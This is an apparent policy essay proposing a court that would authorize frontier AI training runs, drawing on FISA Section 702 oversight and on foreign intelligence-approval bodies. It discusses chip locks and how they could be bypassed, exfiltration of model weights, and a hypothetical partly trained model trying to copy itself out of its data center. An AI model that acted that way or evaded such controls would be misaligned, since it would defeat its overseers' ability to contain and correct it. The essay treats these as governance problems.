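Congress briefly extended Section 702 in April, then let it lapse on 12 June 2026. Under the transition rules, orders and directives already in force remain valid until they expire, so the court's March approval keeps the collection lawful until March 2027.

Companies might have used the lapse to stop cooperating. Nextgov/FCW reported that two had privately warned in 2024 that they would do so if Congress failed to renew the law. That would be difficult, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), because the government can still ask the surveillance court to compel a company, and the court can hold a company that disobeys in contempt. In a similar case in 2008, the court ruled that it could still enforce a directive that a company was resisting, even though the temporary 2007 law under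 which it was issued had expired.

The court can use its contempt power to make a company obey a surveillance order. Using that power against an intelligence agency would be harder, because the executive branch would have to enforce the penalty against itself.

If Congress does not act by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. The program had more than a thousand targets in 2024 for every wiretap or search application the court received in 2025. Many of those targets would also fail the probable cause test for an individual order.

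In a letter a few days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to prepare for this gap. They urged it to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing surveillance. If such an order covered messages held by American companies, it would raise the same question as STELLARWIND, whether the president can authorize surveillance that requires the court's approval under FISA.

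A month after the lapse, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (Roll Call, 2026) found little urgency in Congress. Pressure to renew the law returned after the November elections. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the arrival of a new Democratic majority, which would probably want reforms. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, as supporters of an early renewal. A coalition of 27 groups objected in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026).

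### Publishing the court's opinions

Legislators are deciding whether to renew the program while the latest ruling on its violations remains secret. Those with access to classified material can read Wyden's description of the ruling but cannot discuss the details publicly. In June, Senator Dick Durbin, who had seen the ruling, said other senators would think differently about FISA if they read it, according to VPNLab.io's *Senators: US is illegally hiding a secret FISA court ruling* (2026).

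The executive branch has usually controlled when the public could read the court's opinions. In 2007, though, the court itself refused to release its rulings on the warrantless program, as ABA Journal's *In Rare Public Opinion, US Spy Court Keeps Prior Rulings Secret* reported. The public first heard of Bates's 2011 ruling in 2012, when intelligence officials conceded in a letter to Wyden that the court had found a Fourth Amendment violation "on at least one occasion". As Jon Brodkin reported for Ars Technica, the ruling stayed secret, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released it in August 2013, after the EFF sued.

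Even an order from the surveillance court did not always get a document released. In 2013 the court told the Justice Department to propose redactions to an opinion on the phone records law. The department replied that it would rather keep the whole opinion secret, according to Techdirt's *Feds* (2013).

Congress has since required the government to review significant opinions for release within 180 days. The government released the March 2025 opinion on the 178th day. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported that the deadline for the 2026 ruling passed on 13 September. Attorney General Todd Blanche had said he would meet the deadline when asked in writing in July.

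In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November and the names of the officials responsible. In their letter, they asked why anyone should trust the administration to obey the other limits in Section 702 if it ignored this one, according to VPNLab.io, which cites WIRED. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, also argued that the delay broke the law. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had said before his confirmation that the government was working to declassify the ruling quickly.

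EPIC sued on 24 November, when the ruling was 72 days overdue (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). Earlier cases suggest it may lose. A federal court held that EFF could not use the 2015 transparency law to support a Freedom of Information lawsuit, and let the government withhold six significant opinions in full, according to an EFF account reposted by PogoWasRight. The Supreme Court later declined to hear a claim that the First Amendment gives the public a right to see the opinions (ACLU, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge*).

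A training court should not have to rely on the executive to publish its rulings. The law could let the court release its opinions after a fixed period and let the company and the agency propose redactions. If either missed the deadline, the court would publish its own redacted version.

### Why judges rarely end a running program

Section 702 gives a judge little power to shut down a program outright, because the government can choose to correct defective rules and can usually keep collecting during an appeal.

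The legal test also favors renewal. Judges ask whether agencies are likely to follow the rules in the coming year, and they treat past violations as evidence on that question. By the time of the hearing, the agency has usually switched off the faulty tool, deleted the data or retrained its staff. That gives the judge a reason to expect better compliance, even if earlier corrections did not last.

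Stopping the Section 702 program would have serious and immediate consequences. According to the oversight board's staff, almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained Section 702 information. If a judge ended the program and an attack followed, many people would blame the judge, whereas Americans whose messages an agent improperly read usually never find out. A fault in one search tool can also seem a poor reason to shut down the rest of the program.

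Judges may also show restraint because they depend on the Justice Department to report violations, though this reason is harder to document. If every report led to a shutdown, officials would have a strong motive to look less carefully for them.

Narrower remedies have worked better than the threat of closure. In 2009 the NSA had to ask the court about each search of phone records, and in 2017 it gave up a whole type of collection. The FBI had to start recording its searches for Americans. The agencies changed their practices in each case, so they cannot simply ignore the court. But filtering tools reportedly returned within a year, which suggests that correcting one violation does little to prevent the next.

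### Locks on the chips

An agency can physically continue surveillance after a judge refuses to authorize it, because its equipment works without the judge's approval. A training court could have more control if the chips required its cryptographic signature to operate, because a refusal would then stop the training run even if the developer tried to continue.

| How the court's refusal takes effect | What happens to the run | How someone could get around it |
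|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties for unauthorized training | The chips still work | The president orders the run, or prosecutors do not act |
| An order to the owner of the data center | The owner must disconnect the company | The owner cooperates with the executive, as phone companies did after 2001 |
| A license on each chip that expires | The chips stop or slow down on the expiry date | Whoever issues the licenses renews them without asking the court |
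| A lock that requires the court's signature | The chips reject the job | Someone steals the court's key, replaces the firmware or uses chips without locks |

A lock would also reverse the default that weakens the court under Section 702. With 30-day licenses, a judge who learned of a violation could idle the company's chips by not signing the next license. The company would then have a strong reason to supply the missing facts quickly.

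The same delay would put pressure on the judge. If each of the 100,000 chips in the hypothetical run earned $2 an hour, stopping them would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $100 million over three weeks. The company could also warn of layoffs and say that Chinese competitors would catch up. A judge worried about these consequences might sign and ask for another report, as surveillance judges often have. The judge could resist this pressure more easily if allowed to approve a smaller run or pause only the part in dispute.

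How secure the lock was would depend on who controlled the hardware and software around it. Chip manufacturers sign firmware updates so that customers' chips will accept them. If the manufacturer's signature were enough to remove the lock, the president could ask the manufacturer for an update that removed it, just as the Bush administration asked phone companies for access. Requiring the court to sign updates as well would help only if the chips checked for its signature in circuits that no update could change.

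The court would also need to keep its key out of the executive's reach. If it kept the key on a computer an agency maintained, the agency might be able to sign in the court's name. The court could instead divide the key among devices held by several judges in different cities, so that nobody could authorize a run by seizing a single device.

Even a sound lock would not cover chips sold before locks were required or chips made abroad without them. The government could also order new chips without locks. Making and installing 100,000 of them would take many months and involve people at several companies, some of whom might object or talk to a reporter. This would make a sudden seizure of power harder but not impossible, since STELLARWIND also depended on several companies and stayed out of the newspapers for four years.

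Finally, a lock can enforce only conditions that a chip can check, such as a limit of 10²⁷ operations or a requirement that the court has signed the program. It cannot detect executives secretly using an unfinished model or staff ignoring a bad test result. The FBI's filtering tool broke the search rules inside a system that was otherwise allowed to operate, and a company could break its conditions in the same way. The court would have to discover the violation before it could respond by withholding its next signature.

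### A model that already exists

A court's power drops sharply once training is complete, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Two rules of thumb give a sense of the difference. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training data. An efficient run uses about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, the hypothetical run of 10²⁷ operations therefore gives:

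6 × N × 20N = 10²⁷, so N ≈ 2.9 trillion

At one byte per parameter, the finished model is a 2.9-terabyte file. Someone could copy it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than 40 minutes. About 40 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold and run it, although the company needed 100,000 chips to train it.

Stopping the run early might not help either. If the judge refused to renew the license after 60 days, the company would already have used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and would have a saved, partly trained model.

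The judge could order the company to delete the model, but nobody could be sure that it had destroyed every copy. The FBI failed to delete 72 million items on time, even though its own rules required it to. A company that wanted to keep a valuable model would be much harder to supervise than the FBI.

Controlling large-scale use would be more realistic. The full data center could do about 2,500 times as much work with the model as a hidden group of 40 chips. If the locks also covered running models, the court could keep a company from deploying millions of copies, the kind of use that most worries Davidson and colleagues. It could not prevent a small group from using the model to plan or write code for a cyberattack.

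The court could also refuse to authorize the company's next training run until the company complied. Most developers would take that threat seriously because they need newer models to compete, but it would do little to deter leaders who believed their current model was enough to take power.

A judge would have the most control over a finished model by setting terms before training began. The first order could require the company to encrypt every saved version so that it could run only on approved chips and only with the keyholders' consent. The chips would have to keep the decrypted model out of reach of the company's own engineers, which is a hard security problem. Adding this requirement later would not affect existing unencrypted copies.

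## Whether judges are allowed and equipped to decide on training runs

A judge can set terms for a training run only if the Constitution lets federal courts hear the company's request. Article III limits these courts to concrete disputes ("cases" and "controversies"), and the Supreme Court usually requires the parties to have opposing legal interests. A company asking for permission to train has no obvious opponent when the agency supports its request.

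### Ruling without an opponent

Silberman raised this objection to the surveillance court in 1978, while Congress was still debating whether to create it. The Court of Review answered it in 2002 in *In re Sealed Case*, when Silberman was one of its three judges. Donohue quotes the court as saying it did not think there was "much left" to the argument. The court relied on two Supreme Court rulings issued since 1978, one allowing federal judges to appoint an independent prosecutor and the other allowing them to serve on a commission that wrote sentencing guidelines.

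Defenders of the surveillance court usually reply that its orders resemble ordinary warrants. The Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts* suggests that this resemblance may limit how far the case-or-controversy rule applies to the court. According to Donohue, every Article III court that has considered the surveillance court's status has accepted it as an Article III court. Judges have also rejected objections to its members' seven-year terms, because those members keep their life appointments as district judges.

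The comparison with warrants is weaker when the court approves a whole program. Margulies (2017), in *Searching for Federal Judicial Power*, observes that Section 702 review lacks a warrant's individual facts and looks more like a court checking an agency's rules. He still defends it, arguing that judges should ask whether a new task is consistent with the purpose and practice of the courts, and should give Congress some leeway in fields such as national security and emerging technology. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), the appeal of a man convicted of supporting a terrorist group, a federal appeals court concluded that the surveillance court's role under Section 702 is "novel" but constitutional (quoted in Law & Crime).

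Some of Margulies's reasoning would support creating a training court, because AI is an emerging technology and Congress would be creating the court partly because officials might have a conflict of interest. But he also asks whether Congress has a workable alternative to a court, and a licensing agency is an obvious alternative for training runs.

### A license with a judge's signature

A training authorization is more like a license than a warrant. A judge ruling on a warrant protects a person whose privacy the government wants to intrude on, whereas a judge ruling on a training run would protect the public when a private company wants to do something the law otherwise forbids. Agencies normally make such decisions for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and courts become involved only if somebody sues.

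Citizenship cases are a closer precedent. Under a 1790 law, immigrants petitioned a court, and the judge heard testimony, compared it with the statute and granted or denied citizenship, often with nobody opposing the petition. Pfander and Birk (2015), in *Article III Judicial Power, the Adverse-Party Requirement, and Non-Contentious Jurisdiction*, collect many similar examples, from captured ships to bankruptcy. They argue that Article III allows judges both to settle disputes and to grant uncontested claims, a role Roman lawyers called non-contentious jurisdiction. They conclude that the surveillance court's warrants fit comfortably within this second role, though Margulies points out that their article does not examine Section 702 separately.

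| | Surveillance order | Citizenship petition | Training authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The government | An immigrant | A company, perhaps with the government |
| What approval does | Allows a search or wiretap | Gives the applicant a legal status | Allows the applicant to use its chips |
| What the judge examines | Present facts about the target | Past and present facts about the applicant | Facts about the company and a forecast about its model |
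| Who could suffer from a mistaken approval | Mainly the target | Few people | Possibly millions of people |

One of Pfander and Birk's conditions for uncontested cases is that the applicant must claim a right that a statute grants. A training law would therefore have to guarantee approval to any company that meets its requirements, as FISA does by providing that the judge "shall" enter the order. If the judge could refuse for any reason, the company would have no right to claim.

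The judge's ruling must also be final. In 1792 Congress asked federal judges to assess the pension claims of Revolutionary War veterans, but let the executive branch revise the results, and several judges refused the work. The executive may still decline to act on a final ruling, as it can in extradition. The secretary of state may decide not to hand over a suspect after a judge has certified the case, but may not hand over anyone without the certificate. By the same logic, a company or agency could cancel a run that the court had approved, but no official could start one that the court had refused. The rule that any two of three keyholders can start a run would probably fail this test, because the company and the agency could override the judge. If Congress involves judges at all, Article III thus gives it a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to make the court's veto binding.

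The work must also require judgment. When Congress passed the first copyright law in 1790, it required authors to deposit the titles of their books with the court but had the clerk record them. Accepting the FRONTIER Act's disclosure statements would also be clerical work. Finally, because no opponent will test the application, the judge must investigate the facts and the law independently. Pfander and Birk admit that appeals would do little to enforce this duty and put more hope in the court's habits.

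Other scholars object that many of these old proceedings did involve opposing interests, even if nobody argued the other side. For example, a bankruptcy judge who approves a payment to one creditor leaves less for the rest. Pfander and Birk (2017) reply in *Adverse Interests and Article III* that the Constitution distinguishes "cases" from "controversies", and that only controversies need an opponent. A request under a federal training law would count as a case on their reading, which the Supreme Court has not adopted.

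Congress could reduce the legal risk by naming the agency as the opposing party in every application and requiring it to present the evidence against the run. The case could continue even if the agency agreed with the company. In *United States v. Windsor* (2013), the government agreed with a widow that a federal marriage law was unconstitutional but kept enforcing it against her, and the Supreme Court decided the case. Congress could instead put the decision in a tribunal outside Article III, as it has for tax disputes. Judges there lack guaranteed life tenure, so the tribunal would not have a court's main advantage over an agency.

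### Training as speech

A company denied authorization could also argue that the refusal violated the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether an approval requirement for AI would be a prior restraint.

Whether the First Amendment protects an AI system from government restrictions depends on which part of the system the government restricts. The First Amendment does not protect chips. It probably does not protect a model's weights, the trillions of numbers that training produces, because they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. It probably does protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write, read and discuss. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Lower courts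 have often upheld limits on what software does, including limits on code that helps people make untraceable guns.

If training does involve protected speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licensing system as an administrative prior restraint, which is easier to defend than an outright ban on publication. It needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and denial
- a prompt decision
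- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a denial

A training court would provide judicial review from the start. Deciding who bears the burden of proof is the difficult part. If the government must justify each refusal, requiring permission for a training run loses much of its advantage over ordering one to stop.

In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court ruled that a licensing rule does not need all these safeguards if it is content-neutral, meaning that it applies regardless of what anyone says. A limit on the number of operations and a requirement to protect the data center against theft are both neutral. Refusing a run because the model might explain how to make a virus is harder to defend, because the reason concerns what the model would write. The government would then have to show that the restriction was narrowly tailored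 to a compelling interest.

Mark and Scher think it could sometimes do so. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching two designated terrorist groups peaceful ways to resolve conflicts, without proof that either group was about to attack. Mark and Scher consider AI help with biological weapons a close enough parallel, but warn that some judges may find the danger of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

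A training law could divide the burden of proof between the company and the government. The company would prove the facts it is best placed to know, such as its compute, security and test results. The government would have to justify any refusal based on statements or explanations the model might produce. Companies would keep most of their incentive to disclose facts, and the law would be more likely to survive if a court decided that training was speech.

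In 1979, a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how the hydrogen bomb worked. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, which left the order without a purpose. Control of chips may be more useful than control of information, because an order to keep 100,000 chips idle would still work after the training algorithm became public.

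### The proposal for a drone court

In the early 2010s, politicians considered using the surveillance court as a model for overseeing U.S. drone killings of suspected terrorists abroad. In 2011 the United States killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in Yemen. No judge had reviewed the evidence against him in a trial. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, proposed a court to oversee such killings during John Brennan's confirmation hearings as CIA director in February 2013, according to HuffPost.

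Jeh Johnson, who had recently left his post as the Pentagon's top lawyer, responded that March in a speech, *A "Drone Court"* (Johnson, 2013). Fordham University reported that he thought the idea deserved serious consideration for the sake of the democratic process but saw legal and practical problems. Much would depend on what the judges reviewed. A court that decided whether a named person belonged on a target list would have time to read a file, but one that had to approve each strike might have only minutes.

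Johnson objected on constitutional grounds that the drone court proposal aimed to restrain the president's own power to wage armed conflict and protect the country. He also doubted that the court would add much credibility, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It would have heard secret evidence from only one side, as the surveillance court does, so the public would have had the same difficulty telling whether its approvals meant anything.

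Congress never created the proposed court to authorize lethal strikes. In May 2013 President Obama said that such a court would bring a third branch of government into the process but would raise serious constitutional issues. He instead adopted written rules for the strikes that the executive branch would apply itself.

A court for commercial training runs would face weaker versions of these objections. Congress regularly regulates companies, and a president has no wartime power to decide which of them may train a model for sale. Companies plan large runs months ahead, so a judge would have more time to decide. The judge could also pause a run, which makes mistakes easier to correct than in a decision to kill someone. Johnson's constitutional objection would apply in full if the military trained its own model on its own chips, particularly during a war, because the president could argue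 that the judge was interfering with the choice of weapons.

Even outside wartime, a court has limited power over how the executive branch organizes its staff. In *In re Sealed Case*, the Court of Review warned that the surveillance court might have exceeded its constitutional authority by dictating how Justice Department lawyers and FBI agents could work together. A judge could probably order a company to have two separate teams approve each change to a model. The same order to a Pentagon laboratory would be easier to challenge. Yet a government project may need that safeguard more if the danger is a seizure of power.

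### Forecasts and probable cause

The four judges who ruled on Carter Page lacked the facts to determine whether he was a Russian agent, but the question already had an answer, and better records would have helped them find it. Predicting what an untrained model will be able to do is harder, because a judge with complete access to the company's files would still be uncertain.

Judges do make predictions in other cases, such as whether a defendant is likely to flee before trial or whether a factory will cause irreparable harm unless it closes. Courts have seen many thousands of defendants, so people can check how often predictions about them are right. But frontier training runs are few, and each new one may be larger than any before it.

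How much this matters depends on the legal standard. Congress could tell the judge to weigh everything, borrowing its test from the FRONTIER Act:

> The judge shall authorize the run if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose the judge accepts that the model will bring $50 billion in benefits, that the worst accident would kill a million people, and that the law values each life at $10 million. The accident would then cost $10 trillion, and the judge should approve the run only if its probability is below

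$50 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200

If the company's expert puts the probability of an accident at 1 in 10,000 and the agency's expert puts it at 1 in 50, the judge's choice of expert decides the case. There are no past accidents to calculate the true figure from. The judge could write a careful opinion either way, and an appeals court would have little basis for calling it wrong. A company or president who wanted approval would need only one expert with a low estimate.

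Congress could instead settle the policy questions in advance and leave the judge with facts to check:

> The judge shall authorize the run if the evidence shows that
>
> (a) the chips will run only the program filed with the court, up to the stated number of operations;
>
> (b) an independent evaluator has tested the company's most capable existing model and sent the full results to the court;
>
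> (c) the company has installed the safeguards that the agency's rules require for a model one danger level above the tested model; and
>
> (d) an outside auditor has searched the data, code and existing model for hidden loyalties and has no unresolved findings.
>
> Otherwise the judge shall deny the application.

Under this standard, the judge never has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Condition (c) deals with the forecast of the next model's abilities by adding a margin. If the company's current model can help a trained biologist make a weapon but not an amateur, the company must prepare as if the next one could help an amateur. The agency defines the levels after public debate, and experts can challenge its rules before any application depends on them. This follows Robertson's division of labor between judges and rule-makers.

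The second standard is the one a judge could apply, and it also fits Article III better. Its weakness is that a model could jump two levels in one run. To catch this, the order could require a new test each time the compute doubled. In the hypothetical run of 10²⁷ operations, tests at 1.25, 2.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations would fall on about days 14, 29 and 58. Each time, the judge would rule on an existing model. The tests might still understate what the finished model could do, because developers usually add a good deal of ability in the last stages of training.

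Mark and Scher note that nuclear regulation requires a company to get a permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it. A training law could also require a second approval before anyone used the finished model, when there would be much better evidence. Because a stolen copy needs so few chips to run, this approval could supplement the first but not replace it.

### Technical staff

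The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court says that most of its applications outside Section 702 involve settled law and known technologies, so the judge mainly evaluates the facts about a target. Lawyers can do most of the preparation for that. In cases about training runs, the technology would often be new, and a judge who relied on lawyers alone would have to accept the company's account of it.

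A training court would therefore need permanent engineers as well as technical amici, since someone must notice a problem before the court can ask an amicus about it. The court could start by using existing powers. According to Donohue, federal courts can already appoint auditors and special masters to investigate for them, and can require people to produce statements and attend hearings. These powers would also help the judge meet the duty to investigate that, according to Pfander and Birk, judges have in uncontested cases.

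Hiring engineers would be difficult because AI companies can pay much more than a court. The engineers might also make the real decision, with the judge only signing it. The second legal standard would limit this risk, because a judge can question an engineer much more easily about whether a test took place and what score the model got than about a feeling that a run is safe enough.

### Speed and emergencies

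FISA requires the surveillance court to work "as expeditiously as possible", and the court says the delay from appointing an amicus, or outside adviser, can be a key factor in whether it appoints one. That may make sense when a suspect is about to leave the country, but a company can file early for a training run, so a training law should not let the judge skip outside advice to save a few weeks.

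The law would still need a deadline, because an indefinite wait could amount to an unlawful restraint on speech. Congress would have to decide what happens if the judge misses it. If a missed deadline meant approval, a company could get its run approved by filing more documents than the judge could review in time. If it meant refusal, a judge could block a run without giving reasons. The law could instead send the case automatically to the Court of Review and keep the chips locked until that court ruled.

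It would be a mistake to let training runs start under an emergency clause like FISA's. In the seven days it allows, the hypothetical company's chips could do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. But a company with the capacity Davidson and colleagues cite for 2030, 10²³ operations a second, could do 6 × 10²⁸, enough for 60 runs of the hypothetical size. An official could also claim an emergency whenever a foreign competitor seemed to be ahead.

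Emergencies are a better reason for stopping a run quickly than for starting one quickly, because a mistaken start may produce a model that someone can copy, while a mistaken pause costs money. If a test shows that a partly trained model is trying to copy itself out of the data center, the run should be paused without waiting for a hearing. The agency, the evaluator and the court's own engineers could each be allowed to pause the chips, and a judge would then decide within a few days whether the run can resume.

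### Who chooses the judges

Life tenure protects judges from the president after they are appointed, but it doesn't prevent bias in how they were chosen. The surveillance court says that one to three of its eleven judges leave in a typical year, so a Chief Justice who serves seven years can replace the whole bench. This is a serious flaw in a keyholder, because a president planning to misuse AI would need only one sympathetic official to fill the court with sympathetic judges.

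Choosing judges at random from the ordinary federal trial courts would remove that opportunity. Suppose one in five of these judges would approve anything the president wanted, one in ten would refuse every run out of fear of AI, and the rest would decide correctly. The chance of a bad result then depends on how many judges must agree.

| | One judge | Two of three judges | All three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
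| Chance of approving a dangerous run | 20 percent | 10 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Chance of refusing a harmless run | 10 percent | 3 percent | 27 percent |

A panel that decides by majority does better than a single judge on both counts. Requiring all three judges to approve protects much better against a captured court, but it would lead the panel to refuse more than a quarter of harmless runs the first time. Congress might accept those refusals for joint projects with the government and use majority rule for the rest. The figures assume that the judges decide independently, so a panel would help less if one forceful judge swayed the others or if they shared a fear of falling behind China.

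Choosing judges by lot does not prevent them from gradually adopting the outlook of the applicants they see every week. Donohue counts at least a dozen specialized Article III courts in American history, and one of them, the Commerce Court, illustrates this risk. Congress created it in 1910 to review the orders of the federal railroad regulator. Critics soon accused it of favoring the railroads, and the Senate removed one of its judges, Robert Archbald, for seeking business deals from railroads, including some with cases before his court. Congress abolished the court in 1913, but the remaining judges kept their life appointments and moved to other courts.

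Part-time service and seven-year terms give FISC judges some protection against this. The court's permanent staff do not rotate in the same way. But staff who came from the Justice Department do not always favor it. The department lawyer who had pushed hardest for the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations later became the court's legal advisor, and the court defended the wall even after the department wanted to relax it.

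A training court could copy the part-time service and fixed terms, but its judges would then gain less of the experience that is supposed to justify a specialized court. With ten applications a year and eleven judges sitting alone, each judge would decide about six cases in a seven-year term. If panels of three heard the cases, each judge would take part in about 19. On a court of only three judges, each could hear all 70 cases, but that court would also be the easiest to influence. The larger bench is the better choice because engineers on the staff can make up for the judges' lack of knowledge but not for a loss of independence.

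Even judges chosen by lot would need access to secret material. FISC judges undergo an updated background investigation before they join the court. If the executive branch controlled these investigations for a training court, it could delay or exclude judges it disliked. Congress could set a deadline for each investigation and let a panel of other judges overrule the investigating agency's objection to a judge. The agency then could not decide who would rule on its own training runs.

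## How approval bodies in other countries compare

Several other democracies also require independent approval before an intelligence agency uses its most intrusive powers. They differ from the United States in who decides and in what happens after a refusal. In Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, a minister normally approves the request first, and an independent body then reviews the minister's decision. In Sweden, the agency applies directly to a court.

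| Body | Who decides | Who argues against the request | Who can undo a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's Judicial Commissioners | A serving or former senior judge | Nobody | The head of the commissioners' office |
| Canada's Intelligence Commissioner | A retired judge working part-time | Nobody | The Federal Court |
| The Netherlands' TIB | Two members with long experience in the judiciary and one technical expert | Nobody | The Council of State, for some requests |
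| Sweden's Defence Intelligence Court | A judge and at least two lay specialists | A privacy representative | Nobody |

### Britain, Sweden and the European rulings

British officials call their system the "double lock". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions using the principles courts apply to other official decisions, rather than deciding the matter afresh. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide instead. In urgent cases the warrant takes effect at once, and a commissioner has three working days to rule on it.

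The commissioners' office also inspects how agencies use their powers. It covers more than 600 public authorities, according to the prime minister's written statement to Parliament (Starmer, 2025), and a Technology Advisory Panel works alongside it. Because the inspectors work in the same office, the people who approve requests can learn from them what happened after earlier approvals, while the US surveillance court learns of most violations from the Justice Department.

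An agency may not fix the problems its overseer finds. In October 2026 the office disclosed that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, could not account for thousands of memory sticks, hard drives and other portable devices (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). Some may hold data from interception or hacking. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, said the underlying issues dated back several years. The same weakness at an AI company could be disastrous, since the 2.9-terabyte model from the hypothetical training run would fit on one external hard drive.

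Sweden has something close to the permanent opponent that some critics of the US court want. Its Defence Intelligence Court (Försvarsunderrättelsedomstolen) has ruled on applications to intercept foreign communications since 2009. According to the court's annual report, *Årsredovisning avseende år 2025*, a privacy representative takes part whenever the court considers a permit. The representative protects the interests of individuals in general and has no particular client. The government appoints both the representatives and the court's lay specialists for four years. The specialists are chosen for their knowledge of intelligence work and their ability to explain privacy concerns.

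Each permit must state the purpose of the interception, the channels and search terms the agency may use, and any conditions needed to protect privacy. Nobody can appeal the court's decision, according to the Swedish government report *Integritetsskydd vid signalspaning i försvarsunderrättelseverksamhet*.

No one outside the court knows whether the privacy representatives change any outcomes. The court's annual report lists its rent and salaries but not the number of applications or refusals, and the government has told the court to put certain classified information in a secret annex. The court concludes from its own record that it has helped protect privacy, but the public cannot check this. Its independence is also limited in practice, because it has only four full-time employees and rents its offices from a defense research agency, which supplies its guards and computer support.

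In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against both countries over bulk interception, the collection of communications in large quantities to search later. The cases were *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* and *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*. The judges accepted that governments may intercept in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards". An agency must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the executive must authorize the operation at the outset, and independent supervision and later review must follow. The authorizing body need not be a court, but it must know the purpose of the operation and which communication routes the agency will probably intercept. The European judges examine whether national law clearly defines:

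- the grounds for authorizing bulk interception
- the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
- the procedure for authorization
- the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
- the precautions for sharing it with others
- the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must destroy the material
- how an independent authority supervises compliance, and what it can do about violations
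- how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what powers it has

Britain lost partly because the law in force at the time of the complaint let a minister acting alone authorize bulk interception. (Parliament had since introduced the double lock.) Applications also did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts could use terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

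Sweden already had an independent court to approve interception, but it lost because of gaps in its safeguards at the later stages. The judges objected that it had no clear rule for destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, no duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence with foreign partners, and no effective review after the event.

### A refusal in Canada

Canada publishes more about its refusals. The Intelligence Commissioner reviews certain authorizations for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The commissioner must decide whether the official who gave an authorization had reasonable grounds. *What the overseer saw* (2026), from the blog Lux Ex Umbra, explains that a ministerial authorization takes effect only if the commissioner approves it.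 The commissioner publishes each decision with secret details removed.

One refusal concerned datasets about people who were mostly not suspected of anything. CSIS may collect such a dataset about Canadians only if it belongs to a class the public safety minister has authorized and the commissioner has approved. In January 2023 the minister authorized the same four classes the previous commissioner had approved a year earlier. The new commissioner, Simon Noël, rejected all four on 15 February.

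Noël's first reason, in the Intelligence Commissioner's *Decision and Reasons* (2023), was that the classes were too broad. A Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, had already written in March 2022 that it was "difficult to see how any collection of personal information might be excluded". The minister's file contained no response to this criticism. CSIS argued that narrow classes could prevent it from collecting useful data, and Noël agreed that some breadth was necessary. But the file contained no explanation of how the minister had balanced breadth against precision, and too few examples of what each class would leave out.

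Noël's second reason for refusing was that the minister and CSIS had mostly repeated the statute's privacy protections without describing the techniques or internal procedures CSIS would use to carry them out. He stressed that he was not deciding what he would have done in the minister's place. He refused even under this deferential standard because the reasons he was supposed to review were missing.

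CSIS had collected a dataset in December 2022 under one of the old classes, which then expired. Because of the refusal, no approved class covered the dataset, so CSIS could not ask the Federal Court for permission to keep it. According to a second decision, also titled *Decision and Reasons* (2023), CSIS had to destroy the dataset or ask the minister for a new class that covered it.

In March, CSIS proposed a single class with three narrower criteria, a diagram, and examples of datasets that would fall inside and outside it. Noël approved the class on 1 June, 106 days after the refusal. Because of the February decision, CSIS also amended a separate request to keep a foreign dataset, as the Intelligence Commissioner (2023) noted in approving that request. The narrower class was still in use, unchanged, when it came up for its second renewal in 2025, according to the Intelligence Commissioner's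 *Class of Canadian datasets* (2025).

The refusal visibly changed the agency's behavior. It also shows how much can depend on one person. The previous commissioner had the same legal powers and approved the same four classes, but did not have Mosley's criticism to draw on.

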